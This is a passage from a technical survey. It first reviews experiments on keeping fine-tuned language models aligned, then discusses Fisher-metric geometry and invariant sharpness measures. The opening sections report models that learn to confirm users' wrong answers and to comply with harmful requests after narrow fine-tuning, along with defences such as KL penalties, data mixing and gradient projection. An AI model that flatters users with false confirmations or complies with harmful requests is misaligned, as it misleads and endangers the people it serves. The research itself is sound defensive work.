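A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and answers below 80 counted as misaligned. Simple mixing slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving the examples more weight improved alignment, but the trained model learned the medical behaviour less well. The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, gave the best trade-offs. The results varied little between runs.

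In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model also began to confirm wrong answers, in mathematics and on other subjects. To counter this, they used examples of the assistant rejecting false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty and the representation constraint both looked promising. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient on the capital-city examples, gave the best result. However, the confidence intervals were wide even with six runs per method.

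The subject of the protective examples also mattered, since only examples about greatest common divisors prevented false confirmations on that topic. A small penalty on one subject therefore gives little assurance about another.

Kaczér and colleagues used the fine-tuning data itself for their KL penalty. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four datasets of harmful code or advice. A lower figure is better for general questions. A high figure within the domain means that the model learned the behaviour in the fine-tuning data.

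| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Squared activation distance | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Mixing in random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Mixing in the original model's responses | 1.9% | 36.6% |
| Mixing in selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The selected examples excluded refusals and were those that deliberately misaligned models predicted much less well than the original model did. The KL penalty prevented most of the general misalignment but nearly halved what the model learned within the domain. This reduced learning is expected when the penalty and the task loss use the same inputs, because every change the task requires also raises the penalty.

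On the arithmetic task mentioned earlier, where the operators had new meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy, but the model with the KL penalty stayed at 0 to 1 per cent. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, none of which the original model answered correctly. Accuracy there was 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 per cent without it. These scores, like those in the table, come from single runs.

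Mixing did much better here than in Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment, so which method works better seems to depend on the examples. Azarbal and colleagues think their KL penalty worked better because the protective responses did not come from the model itself. Training on those responses taught the model the dataset's style, and some of the responses were not especially aligned. The KL penalty used the same texts but took its targets from the original model.

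Goel, Maji and Mazumder try to reduce the penalty's cost by changing its weight during training. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026), each batch receives a risk score s between 0 and 1, and the weight of the KL term is

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)·s

while the task loss has weight 1 − β. Risky data thus count for more in the penalty, much as if μ gave them more weight. One version computes s from the frozen reference model's activations, which training cannot change. The other asks a separate language model to judge the responses.

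After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters complied with about 97 per cent of harmful requests. With the adaptive penalty, they complied with 1.7 to 9.1 per cent, compared with 4.3 to 14 per cent for an existing constrained method. But all the training examples were harmful, so s was probably high throughout and the penalty close to a strong constant one. The main comparisons do not include a KL penalty with a fixed weight, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from adapting the weight.

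## Measures built on the Fisher metric

A KL penalty requires running the reference network alongside the network in training on every batch. Near the reference, a quadratic formula in the parameters approximates the KL divergence. Its coefficients form the Fisher matrix, which the developer can compute once and store. Several penalties and sharpness measures use this formula in place of ordinary squared distance.

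### The second-order term of the KL divergence

Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that a network with parameters θ gives to output y on input x, and let δ be a small change in the parameters. The divergence between the old and new networks is

KL(p_θ‖p_θ₊δ) = E[log p_θ(y|x) − log p_θ₊δ(y|x)]

where E averages over inputs x from μ and over outputs y drawn from p_θ. We can expand the second logarithm in powers of δ. The first-order term is −E[∇log p_θ]·δ, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 for every θ. The second-order term is ½δᵀFδ, where

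F = E[∇log p_θ(y|x) ∇log p_θ(y|x)ᵀ]

is the Fisher matrix. Among small changes of equal length, those with a larger δᵀFδ shift the output distribution more, as *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) notes.

Take the network y = abx, with noise of variance 1 on the output and inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient of log p is (y − abx)·x·(b, a), so F has the rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and

δᵀFδ = (b·δ_a + a·δ_b)²

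This is the square of the first-order change in the slope ab. It is zero for a small step along the orbit, because such a step leaves the slope unchanged to first order.

### Changing coordinates, and Chentsov's theorem

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of a network's new coordinates with respect to its old ones. Changing coordinates turns a small change δ into Jδ and, by the chain rule, turns F into J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹. The factors of J cancel, so δᵀFδ stays the same. For example, raising a by 0.02 at (a, b) = (2, 3) gives δᵀFδ = 9 × 0.0004 = 0.0036. In logarithmic coordinates, every entry of F is (ab)² = 36 and the step is about 0.01, so δᵀFδ is again about 0.0036.

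*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that every Riemannian metric has this property, not just the Fisher metric. A Riemannian metric assigns a length to each small change through a positive-definite matrix that varies smoothly from point to point. Chentsov's theorem singles out the Fisher metric by adding a condition on the outputs.

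For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, the Fisher metric gives a small change u the squared length Σuᵢ²/pᵢ. If the probabilities (½, ½) change by (0.1, −0.1), the squared length is 0.04. If a fair coin, independent of the network, splits the first outcome into two, the probabilities (¼, ¼, ½) change by (0.05, 0.05, −0.1). The squared length is still 0.04, but the ordinary squared length falls from 0.02 to 0.015. By Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric, up to a constant factor, that stays the same under all such splits, for any number of outcomes and any proportions of the split.

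The theorem has several versions with different conditions, which Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, sets out:

- The original version covers models with finitely many outcomes. The metric must exist on all such models and be invariant under every sufficient statistic, a function of the data that keeps all the information about which distribution in the model produced them.
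- A later version covers all smooth positive densities on a compact space of at least two dimensions. It requires invariance under every smooth, invertible relabelling of the data.
- Dowty's own version covers a single exponential family, such as the normal distributions, and families derived from it. It requires invariance only under the family's standard sufficient statistics, and that n independent samples multiply squared length by n. It also needs a mild continuity condition.

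*Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) derives uniqueness from a different requirement, that randomly processing the data never increases the length of a change.

A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the original version of the theorem applies to each next-token distribution. The theorem does not determine how to weight the inputs, so the designer must still choose μ. It also applies only to output distributions, so it gives no reason to prefer the Fisher metric for measuring a property of the mechanism.

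### Small steps: the natural gradient

The Fisher metric works best for single training steps, which are short. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, write natural gradient descent as a penalised problem that the optimiser solves afresh at every step. It chooses the δ that minimises

∇L·δ + (1/2η)·δᵀFδ

where L is the task loss. The solution is δ = −ηF⁻¹∇L, and δᵀFδ is about twice the KL divergence that the step causes.

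Suppose the data call for a slope of 7 and training starts at (2, 3) or (6, 1), both with slope 6. One step of ordinary gradient descent with η = 0.01 raises the slope by 0.13 from (2, 3) but by 0.37 from (6, 1). One natural-gradient step with η = 0.5 raises it to 6.509 and 6.501. (F has no inverse here, so this calculation uses the pseudoinverse, which picks the shortest of the possible steps.)

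The small remaining difference comes from second-order terms. Kristiadi and colleagues note that natural-gradient steps of finite size are likewise invariant to changes of coordinates only to first order, and that the discrepancy grows with the step size.

### Long distances: elastic weight consolidation

A regulariser has to compare networks that may be far apart. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), to keep a network from losing old tasks as it learns new ones. After training on the old task ends at θ*, the penalty is

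(λ/2)·(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*)

with F computed at θ* and then held fixed. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the Bayesian derivation. The old data define a probability distribution over parameters, and a normal distribution centred on θ* approximates it. The negative logarithm of that normal distribution is the quadratic penalty, apart from a constant.

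At θ* = (1, 1) in the network y = abx, every entry of F is 1. The table compares two moves, omitting the factor λ/2. It also includes the version that keeps only the diagonal of F, which most developers use in practice.

| New (a, b) | New slope | Full F | Diagonal of F | Twice the exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, ½) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With the full Fisher matrix, the penalty is positive for an equivalent network and zero for a network whose output no longer depends on its input. So over finite distances the quadratic form is not invariant, and it can fail to distinguish networks that compute different functions. The diagonal version penalises the constant-output network, but only because it equals ordinary squared distance at this point, and it also penalises the equivalent network.

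This gap can affect training. Suppose a new task has a target slope of 0, so the objective is ½(ab)² plus (λ/2)(a + b − 2)². The only minima are (2, 0) and (0, 2), where both terms are zero for any λ. If training starts near (1, 1), any small imbalance between a and b grows until training reaches one of these minima. An exact KL penalty with the same coefficient would keep the slope at λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 10.

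The quadratic form is accurate over short distances. It gives about 0.00008 for moving along the orbit from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.909), compared with 0.04 for moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1). The error grows with distance because the orbit curves away from the straight line along which F predicts no change.

Logarithmic coordinates turn the orbits into straight lines. In these coordinates, the quadratic penalty for moving to (2, ½) is exactly zero, and the penalty for approaching (2, 0) grows without limit as b → 0. The penalty therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, even though F transforms correctly. This is because J converts only small changes, not the difference between two distant points.

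Adding up the lengths of many small steps, with F recomputed at each one, removes both faults. In the example, the length of a path is the total change in slope along it, so the shortest path to (2, ½) has length 0 and the shortest path to (2, 0) has length 1. Half the square of this distance approximates the KL divergence between nearby distributions, and in this example the two are equal. But finding the shortest path for a large network would be much harder than computing the KL divergence.

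### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang and colleagues apply the Fisher matrix to the parameters themselves instead of to a change in them. Their Fisher–Rao norm is defined by

‖θ‖²_fr = θᵀF(θ)θ

where F may use the gradients of any smooth loss ℓ. For a network with L hidden layers, no biases and an activation function such as ReLU, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output f by c to the power L + 1. It follows that θ·∇f = (L + 1)f, and for a network with one output the norm becomes

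‖θ‖²_fr = (L + 1)²·E[(f·∂ℓ/∂f)²]

The right-hand side depends on the parameters only through f. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same norm, even if their parameters lie on different orbits.

For y = abx with slope s = ab, the squared norm is 4s². Penalising it therefore shrinks the slope but, unlike weight decay, never makes it exactly zero. With the absolute-value loss, the norm is (L + 1) times the root mean square of the output, so penalising the norm amounts to penalising large outputs.

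Despite its name, this is not a true norm, because it violates the triangle inequality. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have norm 0, but their sum (1, 1) has norm 2. It is exactly invariant only to linear changes of coordinates. If a program stores the logarithms of a and b and applies the same formula, the norm at a = b = 1 changes from 2 to 0.

Biases can also give equivalent networks different norms. Suppose a network outputs 1 on every input. With the same noise as before, its squared norm is 1 if the output bias supplies the 1, but 4 if a hidden neuron with bias 1 and outgoing weight 1 supplies it. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), which uses the norm to measure sharpness, accordingly limits its claim of invariance to architectures that meet the assumptions.

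### Sharpness measured against the Fisher metric

Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) penalises it by looking for the weights within a distance ρ that give the highest loss, and using the gradient there to update the original weights. To first order, the loss rises by ρ‖∇L‖ between the two. If the slope in the two-weight example is off by 1, this rise is 3.6ρ at (2, 3) and 6.1ρ at (6, 1), so SAM penalises two equivalent networks differently.

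Fisher SAM, a variant from 2022, searches the region where δᵀFδ ≤ ρ². The worst step is then

δ = ρF⁻¹∇L/√(∇LᵀF⁻¹∇L)

and the loss rises by ρ at both settings. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) includes this variant in its account of SAM, on the grounds that a meaningful sharpness measure should take the geometry of the parameters into account.

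The version that is practical to run is much cruder. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025) report in *Monge SAM* that it keeps only the diagonal of F, estimates each entry fᵢ by squaring a batch's average gradient, and replaces the inverse with 1/(1 + ηfᵢ). They propose a different metric, I + ∇L∇Lᵀ, whose exact inverse is easy to compute. With this metric, SAM's step is divided by √(1 + ‖∇L‖²).

In the example with an error of 1, the loss then rises by 0.96ρ at (2, 3) and 0.99ρ at (6, 1), so it is almost invariant. But with an error of 0.1, it rises by 0.34ρ and 0.52ρ. As the gradient shrinks near a minimum, the identity matrix I dominates and the method reverts to SAM. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis call the method reparameterisation-invariant, but that holds only if a change of coordinates also converts I. A program that recomputes the formula in new coordinates leaves I unchanged, and so uses a different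 metric.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures sharpness at a minimum by tr(F⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, H transforms as F does, so the factors of J cancel in the trace. The argument also covers symmetries, because equivalent networks have the same output distributions. However, the paper's theory assumes that F is positive definite, and exact continuous symmetries make F singular.

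In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use the sum of Hᵢᵢ/(Fᵢᵢ + λ) as an estimate, where λ is a small damping constant that prevents division by zero. Rescaling whole layers without changing the network's function still changed this estimate, though less than it changed the trace of H. They attribute this to the diagonal estimator. But multiplying a weight by c divides both Hᵢᵢ and Fᵢᵢ by c², so without λ their ratio would stay the same. The damping constant and sampling noise are more likely causes.

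On the MNIST digits, the estimate was also about 500 times the trace of H at every batch size, so dividing by the Fisher matrix did little more than rescale the trace. Ahmed and colleagues attribute such proportionality to a Fisher matrix that is nearly the same in all directions. A damping constant larger than most of the matrix's entries would have the same effect.

### What the approximations break

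The full Fisher matrix for one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, so work on language models usually keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. *FisherEdit* (2026) uses the diagonal to protect important weights while changing facts a model has stored. It estimates the diagonal once, from 1,000 exam questions, and reuses it for every edit in a sequence. *MixSD* (2026) uses the diagonal after training, to weight how far each parameter has moved from the base model.

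Rescaling individual weights doesn't change a diagonal Fisher penalty, but rotating the coordinates can. Multiplying a weight by c in both the reference and the new network multiplies its squared displacement by c² and divides its Fisher entry by c², so the two changes cancel. In the example, the diagonal penalty at (1, 1) for the displacement (1, −1) is 2. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, F becomes diagonal, with entries 2 and 0, the displacement lies entirely along the second axis, and the penalty is 0. Rotating the residual stream of a language model mixes weights in the same way, so the diagonal penalty can change even if we apply the same rotation to both models.

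Rescaling only the new network is a harder test, which the diagonal fails even for tiny steps. The displacement (ε, −ε) from (1, 1) follows the orbit to first order, and the full matrix gives it a penalty of 0. The diagonal gives 2ε² because it omits the off-diagonal entries, which account for a change in b cancelling a change in a.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps more of the matrix. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses it for language models. For each layer it stores A, the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x, and C, the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g at the layer's outputs. The penalty on a change ΔW is

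tr(ΔWᵀ·C·ΔW·A)

For the weight matrix above, A and C together have about 34 million entries. If an invertible matrix transforms the layer's inputs or outputs, A and C change to match, so rotation doesn't change the penalty. But the penalty treats layers separately, so it still penalises moving scale from one layer to the next.

Many implementations also change which gradients they average. The true Fisher matrix uses outputs sampled from the model, whereas the empirical Fisher uses the recorded answers in a dataset. If y = abx fits its data perfectly, every gradient on the recorded answers is zero, and so is the empirical Fisher, although changing the slope would still change the outputs. Averaging gradients over a batch before squaring them introduces another error, because gradients of 1 and −1 cancel. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) finds that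 the most common way of computing the matrix in that field is even cruder than the empirical Fisher.

Crude approximations of the Fisher metric can still be useful. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the Fisher diagonal in elastic weight consolidation with the running average of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already store. Both the diagonal and its replacement worked significantly better than weighting every parameter equally. This result supports using them as rough measures of a parameter's importance, a use that does not require exact invariance.

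### Determinants and volumes

A continuous symmetry makes the Fisher matrix F singular. Moving along the orbit leaves the outputs unchanged, so Fδ = 0 for any δ in that direction. The Jeffreys prior, a standard coordinate-independent prior, has a density proportional to √det F, which is therefore zero at every setting of the parameters. The function-space prior of Qiu and colleagues divided by a similar determinant and became infinite for the same reason.

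Two obvious fixes make the measure depend on position again. Multiplying only the nonzero eigenvalues of F gives a² + b² in the example, which is 13 at (2, 3) and 37 at (6, 1). Damping F by adding a small multiple of the identity gives a determinant that also depends on a² + b².

A sound correction measures volume in the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point. Dong and Cheng construct this space for shallow networks. They exclude parameter settings with inactive or duplicate neurons and other special cases, so that only movement along an orbit leaves the function unchanged to first order. In the example, the quotient has one coordinate, the slope, and its Fisher matrix is 1 for every nonzero slope. The slopes from 1 to 2 therefore have volume 1, wherever on their orbits the networks lie. Sharpness is simpler to handle, because at a minimum H is also zero along the orbit, and tr(F⁻¹H)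 remains invariant with the pseudoinverse in place of the inverse.

*Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* uses the Euclidean metric to split each update into a part along the orbits of the attention symmetries and a part perpendicular to them. The split is well defined, but it depends on the network's position on its orbit, because general invertible matrices do not preserve right angles. *Curvature Meets Bispectrum* (Wang and Wang, 2026) instead uses the curvature of the quotient space to help test whether two attention layers are equivalent.

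### Carrying the metric along

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute coordinate-dependent training paths to an unstated metric. That unstated metric also explains why sharpness depends on coordinates. Suppose the best slope is 6 and training has reached (2, 3). The trace of the Hessian is 13 in the original coordinates and 72 in logarithms. Computing 13 this way implicitly uses the Euclidean metric G = I. In logarithms this metric becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 9, and tr(G⁻¹H) is 36/4 + 36/9 = 13 again.

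For any metric G, a change of coordinates turns G⁻¹H into J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same trace, determinant and eigenvalues. This kind of invariance therefore does not require the Fisher metric. The Fisher metric is more convenient because standard software computes it correctly in whatever coordinates the program uses, whereas a developer has to convert the Euclidean metric by hand.

Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network and computed an approximate log marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models, of −212.7. When they rewrote the same network with weight normalisation, the usual formula gave −227.1, although the loss had not changed. Someone comparing two models could therefore reach a different conclusion just by parameterising one of them differently.

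Transforming the metric along with the coordinates does not make equivalent networks score the same, because networks such as (2, 3) and (6, 1) are still different points in every coordinate system. For a measure to be invariant under a symmetry, the metric must also give a small change the same length before and after the symmetry transforms it. The table gives tr(G⁻¹H) for three metrics, using the pseudoinverse for the Fisher metric.

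| Metric | (2, 3) | (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean in the weights | 13 | 37 |
| Euclidean in their logarithms | 72 | 72 |
| Fisher | 1 | 1 |

The quantity in each row stays the same in every coordinate system, but only the last two are invariant to rescaling. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work and do not recommend a particular metric. The choice of metric also affects empirical conclusions. When they measured sharpness with the metric implied by each optimiser, Adam's minima were much sharper than those of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

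The two invariant rows also differ in whether they depend on the size of the best slope. If that slope were s instead of 6, the logarithmic metric would give 2s², but the Fisher metric would still give 1 for any nonzero s. When a network's predicted distribution matches the data exactly, the Hessian of the expected loss equals the Fisher matrix, so tr(F⁻¹H) is just the number of independent directions in which the function can change.

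## Evidence from sharpness: does invariance make a measure better?

Sharpness measured against the Fisher metric can reduce to a count of directions, which is little help in judging which of two good solutions is better. Other invariant versions of sharpness keep more information. Researchers have tested whether several of them predict generalisation (performance on data outside the training set), as sharpness is supposed to.

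Sharpness may be linked to generalisation because the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data. A small shift of the surface should do little harm if the training loss rises slowly around a solution, but it could raise the loss a lot at the bottom of a narrow valley. Keskar and colleagues supported this idea in 2016 by finding that networks trained with large batches generalised worse and ended at sharper minima.

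### A sharper minimum for the same function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that symmetries rule out any strict link between sharpness and generalisation. They could turn a ReLU network at a minimum into an equivalent network at an arbitrarily sharp minimum.

In the two-weight example, the two most common measures of sharpness, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, both equal a² + b² at a minimum. Rescaling (2, 3) to (600, 0.01) therefore raises the sharpness from 13 to about 360,000, although the two networks must generalise equally well.

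This means that raw sharpness partly measures where on its orbit a network has ended up. There could still be a correlation among the networks that training produces, because training rarely ends near (600, 0.01). In this example, penalising the trace would be identical to weight decay.

### Removing the dependence on scale

One way to make sharpness invariant is to take its infimum over all rescalings of the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. In the two-weight example, this gives 2|ab| = 12. The method fails for weights in front of a normalisation layer, because multiplying them by α divides their Hessian by α², so the infimum is zero for every such network.

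Elementwise adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this problem by letting each weight move only in proportion to its own size. The worst-case version is

max of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ

where the division is entry by entry. If a symmetry multiplies a weight by c, the allowed movement grows by the same factor, so the perturbed networks compute the same functions as before. The average-case version draws each δᵢ from a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. At a minimum and for small ρ, it is approximately

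(ρ²/2)·Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

The sum is b²a² + a²b² = 72 at every minimum of the two-weight example, which is also the trace of the Hessian in logarithmic coordinates.

Adaptive sharpness is invariant to rescaling but not to rotation. In the network (w₁·w₂)x with w₁ = (3, 0) and w₂ = (2, 0), the sum is again 72. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees halves it to 36 without changing the function. Raw sharpness, like weight decay, is invariant to rotation but not to rescaling.

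Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's logits. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its logits by a large number drives both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. This scaling is not a symmetry, because it changes the predicted probabilities, but it leaves the predicted classes and the test error unchanged. A common correction divides each logit vector by its standard deviation across the classes.

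### Adaptive sharpness and test error

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. They used Kendall's rank correlation τ, which compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders)/(all pairs)

τ would be 1 if sharpness ordered every pair correctly, and about 0 if the ordering were random. A τ of 0.30 means that sharpness orders 65 per cent of pairs correctly.

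| Models | Training | Correlation of adaptive sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers | From scratch on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models | Pretrained, then 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet, consistently negative on three altered versions of it |
| 50 BERT language models | Fine-tuned on sentence pairs, differing only in random seed | At most 0.04 |
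| 200 ResNet-18 image classifiers | From scratch on CIFAR-10 | Strong within groups with the same data augmentation, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
| 200 vision transformers | From scratch on CIFAR-10 | As low as −0.68 |

The models' test errors differed enough for a good measure to separate them. In the first group, errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. The BERT models did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their errors on one set of unusual sentence pairs ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. Even there, sharpness did not predict which models would fail.

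On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only models with at most 1 per cent training error, because worst-case sharpness far from a minimum mostly reflects the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness and several values of ρ. They found no case where sharpness correlated well with test error overall, or even where the flattest models reliably generalised well.

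The learning rate explains part of this. Higher learning rates led to lower adaptive sharpness in both CIFAR-10 groups and in the CLIP models. When a ResNet trains from scratch, a high learning rate often helps generalisation, so low sharpness goes with low test error. Fine-tuning CLIP at a high learning rate damages features the model learned from a much larger dataset, so low sharpness goes with high error on altered images. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and (in networks with normalisation layers) weight decay affect the same noise in training as the learning rate does. A study that varies all four may therefore be testing one trend several times.

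### Geodesic sharpness

da Silva and colleagues blame the poor results for transformers on the attention symmetries, which make half the parameters redundant in a layer whose weight matrices are all square. The rotation example above is a small case of what adaptive sharpness misses.

Their replacement, geodesic sharpness, is the largest rise in the loss within a distance ρ on the quotient space. It differs from adaptive sharpness in how it perturbs the weights:

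1. A metric that the symmetries preserve sets the length of each perturbation. For two matrices G and H that affect the network only through the product GHᵀ, one choice gives a change (A, B) the squared length tr((GᵀG)⁻¹AᵀA) + tr((HᵀH)⁻¹BᵀB). This measures each change relative to the whole matrix instead of entry by entry.
2. The perturbation starts perpendicular to the orbit under this metric, so none of it goes into movement that leaves the function unchanged.
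3. The weights then follow a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line under the metric.

In the two-weight example, this metric is δ_a²/a² + δ_b²/b², and the geodesics multiply both weights by the same growing factor. With ρ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.415 from both (2, 3) and (6, 1). Adaptive sharpness, which uses a straight line instead, gives 0.386 at both points. For attention layers, da Silva and colleagues approximate the geodesic to second order. They say that keeping only the first-order term yields the existing adaptive measures, and that the higher-order terms are crucial for recovering a correlation with generalisation.

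The formula requires GᵀG and HᵀH to be invertible, but with trained attention weights they may not be. Da Silva and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity to each. This slightly breaks the invariance, but they found that a small enough multiple did not affect the results.

They tested geodesic sharpness on large vision transformers and on language models that classify text, and report stronger correlations with generalisation than any they knew of in earlier work. To serve as a penalty, however, a measure also needs a positive correlation wherever a developer uses it, because penalising a measure with a consistently negative correlation would push training towards worse models.

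### Invariant measures that disagree

Removing the symmetries does not determine what to measure on the quotient space. Under the first metric, a solution with slope 6 is four times as sharp as one with slope 3. Da Silva and colleagues also use a second metric, which for two weights is b²δ_a² + a²δ_b² and is just as compatible with the symmetry. Under this metric, the loss in the two-weight example rises by ρ² whatever the slope of the solution. Da Silva and colleagues compare the choice of metric to preconditioning, which determines how an optimiser scales its steps.

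Andriushchenko and colleagues show how much such choices matter in diagonal linear networks, which are many two-weight networks side by side. These networks predict β·x, where βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitably standardised inputs, several invariant versions of sharpness at a minimum reduce to familiar norms of β. In the table, balanced scaling lets uᵢ move in proportion to √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and vᵢ in proportion to √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|).

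| Version of sharpness | Formula, up to a constant | β = (3, 0, 0, 0) | β = (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, balanced scaling | Sum of absolute values | 3 | 4 |
| Worst case, balanced scaling | Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 |
| Average case, scaled by each weight's size | Sum of squares | 9 | 4 |

The sparse solution is flatter under the first version, and the dense one is flatter under the other two. If the true β has few nonzero entries, the first version is the best guide to generalisation, whereas the second suits a dense β. All three depend only on the function, so the symmetry gives no basis for choosing between them, and a designer has to know something about the data.

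Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 of these networks on data with a sparse true β. A suitable average-case measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss and did better than raw sharpness, so invariance helped once the rest of the definition suited the problem.

### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, change what sharpness measures. They argue that generalisation depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions, not on its total or its maximum. For one layer's Hessian with eigenvalues λᵢ, let pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ. Rényi sharpness is the negative of the Rényi entropy,

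−(1/(1 − α))·log Σ pᵢ^α

where α is a positive number other than 1 that sets how much weight the large eigenvalues get. As α approaches 1, this becomes the negative logarithm of the Hessian's effective rank.

Multiplying a layer by c divides all its eigenvalues by c² and leaves the pᵢ unchanged, so the measure is invariant to rescaling whole layers. But this also means that, like other ratios, it ignores the eigenvalues' overall size. With α = ½, eigenvalues of 100 and 100 give −0.69, while eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give −0.47. The second minimum therefore counts as sharper, although the loss rises far more slowly around it.

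The invariance does not extend to rescaling single neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons that respond to different inputs, and each contributes an eigenvalue of 1. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 reduces its eigenvalue to 0.01. The sharpness then rises from −0.69 to −0.18, whereas adaptive sharpness would not change.

Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) than adaptive sharpness and several other measures did. They tested ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They call invariance "a necessary, but not sufficient, requirement", since many invariant measures differ in how well they capture the spectrum.

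The correlations probably look better than they would in practice. Zhang and colleagues plotted results for the value of α that gave the highest correlation, and they also searched 13 values of ρ for the adaptive measure. They varied the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay to produce different models, and in comparisons of this kind sharpness may mainly reflect training noise. In the 2023 tests, adaptive sharpness also did well among ResNets that shared the same augmentation, but it failed when the comparison included different groups.

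Zhang and colleagues also directly test sharpness as a penalty. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Adaptive SAM searches a region scaled by the size of each weight, and RSAM is their own method.

| Network and data | No penalty | SAM | Adaptive SAM | Fisher SAM | RSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.60 | 74.86 | 75.20 | 74.91 | 75.71 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.47 | 83.55 | 83.56 | 83.48 | 83.67 |
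| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 59.62 | 60.70 | 62.56 | 61.21 | 63.33 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 88.27 | 89.38 | 88.78 | 89.41 | 89.58 |

Ordinary SAM, which is not invariant, gained between 1.1 and 2.3 points over training without a penalty. Making the search region adaptive added almost 2 points on TinyImageNet and less than half a point in the first two rows. It lowered the score of the fine-tuned transformer by 0.6 points.

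RSAM did best in every row, but it is not invariant either. To save computation, it replaces the Hessian's eigenvalues with the squared entries of the gradient, pooled across all layers. With α = ½, the penalty is the negative of the gradient's Hoyer ratio. In the two-weight example, the gradient is proportional to (b, a), so the ratio is 1.39 at (2, 3) and 1.15 at (6, 1). Exact invariance to rescaling therefore cannot explain RSAM's results.

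### Theorems about quotient flatness

Correlations cannot show why sharpness would affect generalisation. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves a chain of bounds that connects the two. The bounds do not depend on where a network lies on its orbit. Quotient flatness, written Flat, is the trace of the Hessian of the loss on the quotient space. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper minimum.

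The theory covers networks with a single output and squared loss that fit every training example exactly. At such a solution, Flat equals the average over training examples of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², the squared length of the output's gradient on the quotient space. The chain then has three steps:

1. If stochastic gradient descent with batch size B and learning rate η is stable near the solution, in the sense that one step does not increase the expected squared size of any small displacement, then Flat is at most 2B/η.
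2. The average squared slope of the output with respect to the input is at most a constant K times Flat. K depends on the size of the first layer's weights, the length of the inputs and the choice of representative on each orbit.
3. The expected squared error on new data is at most 2νε²(K·Flat + L²) + 4M²δ.

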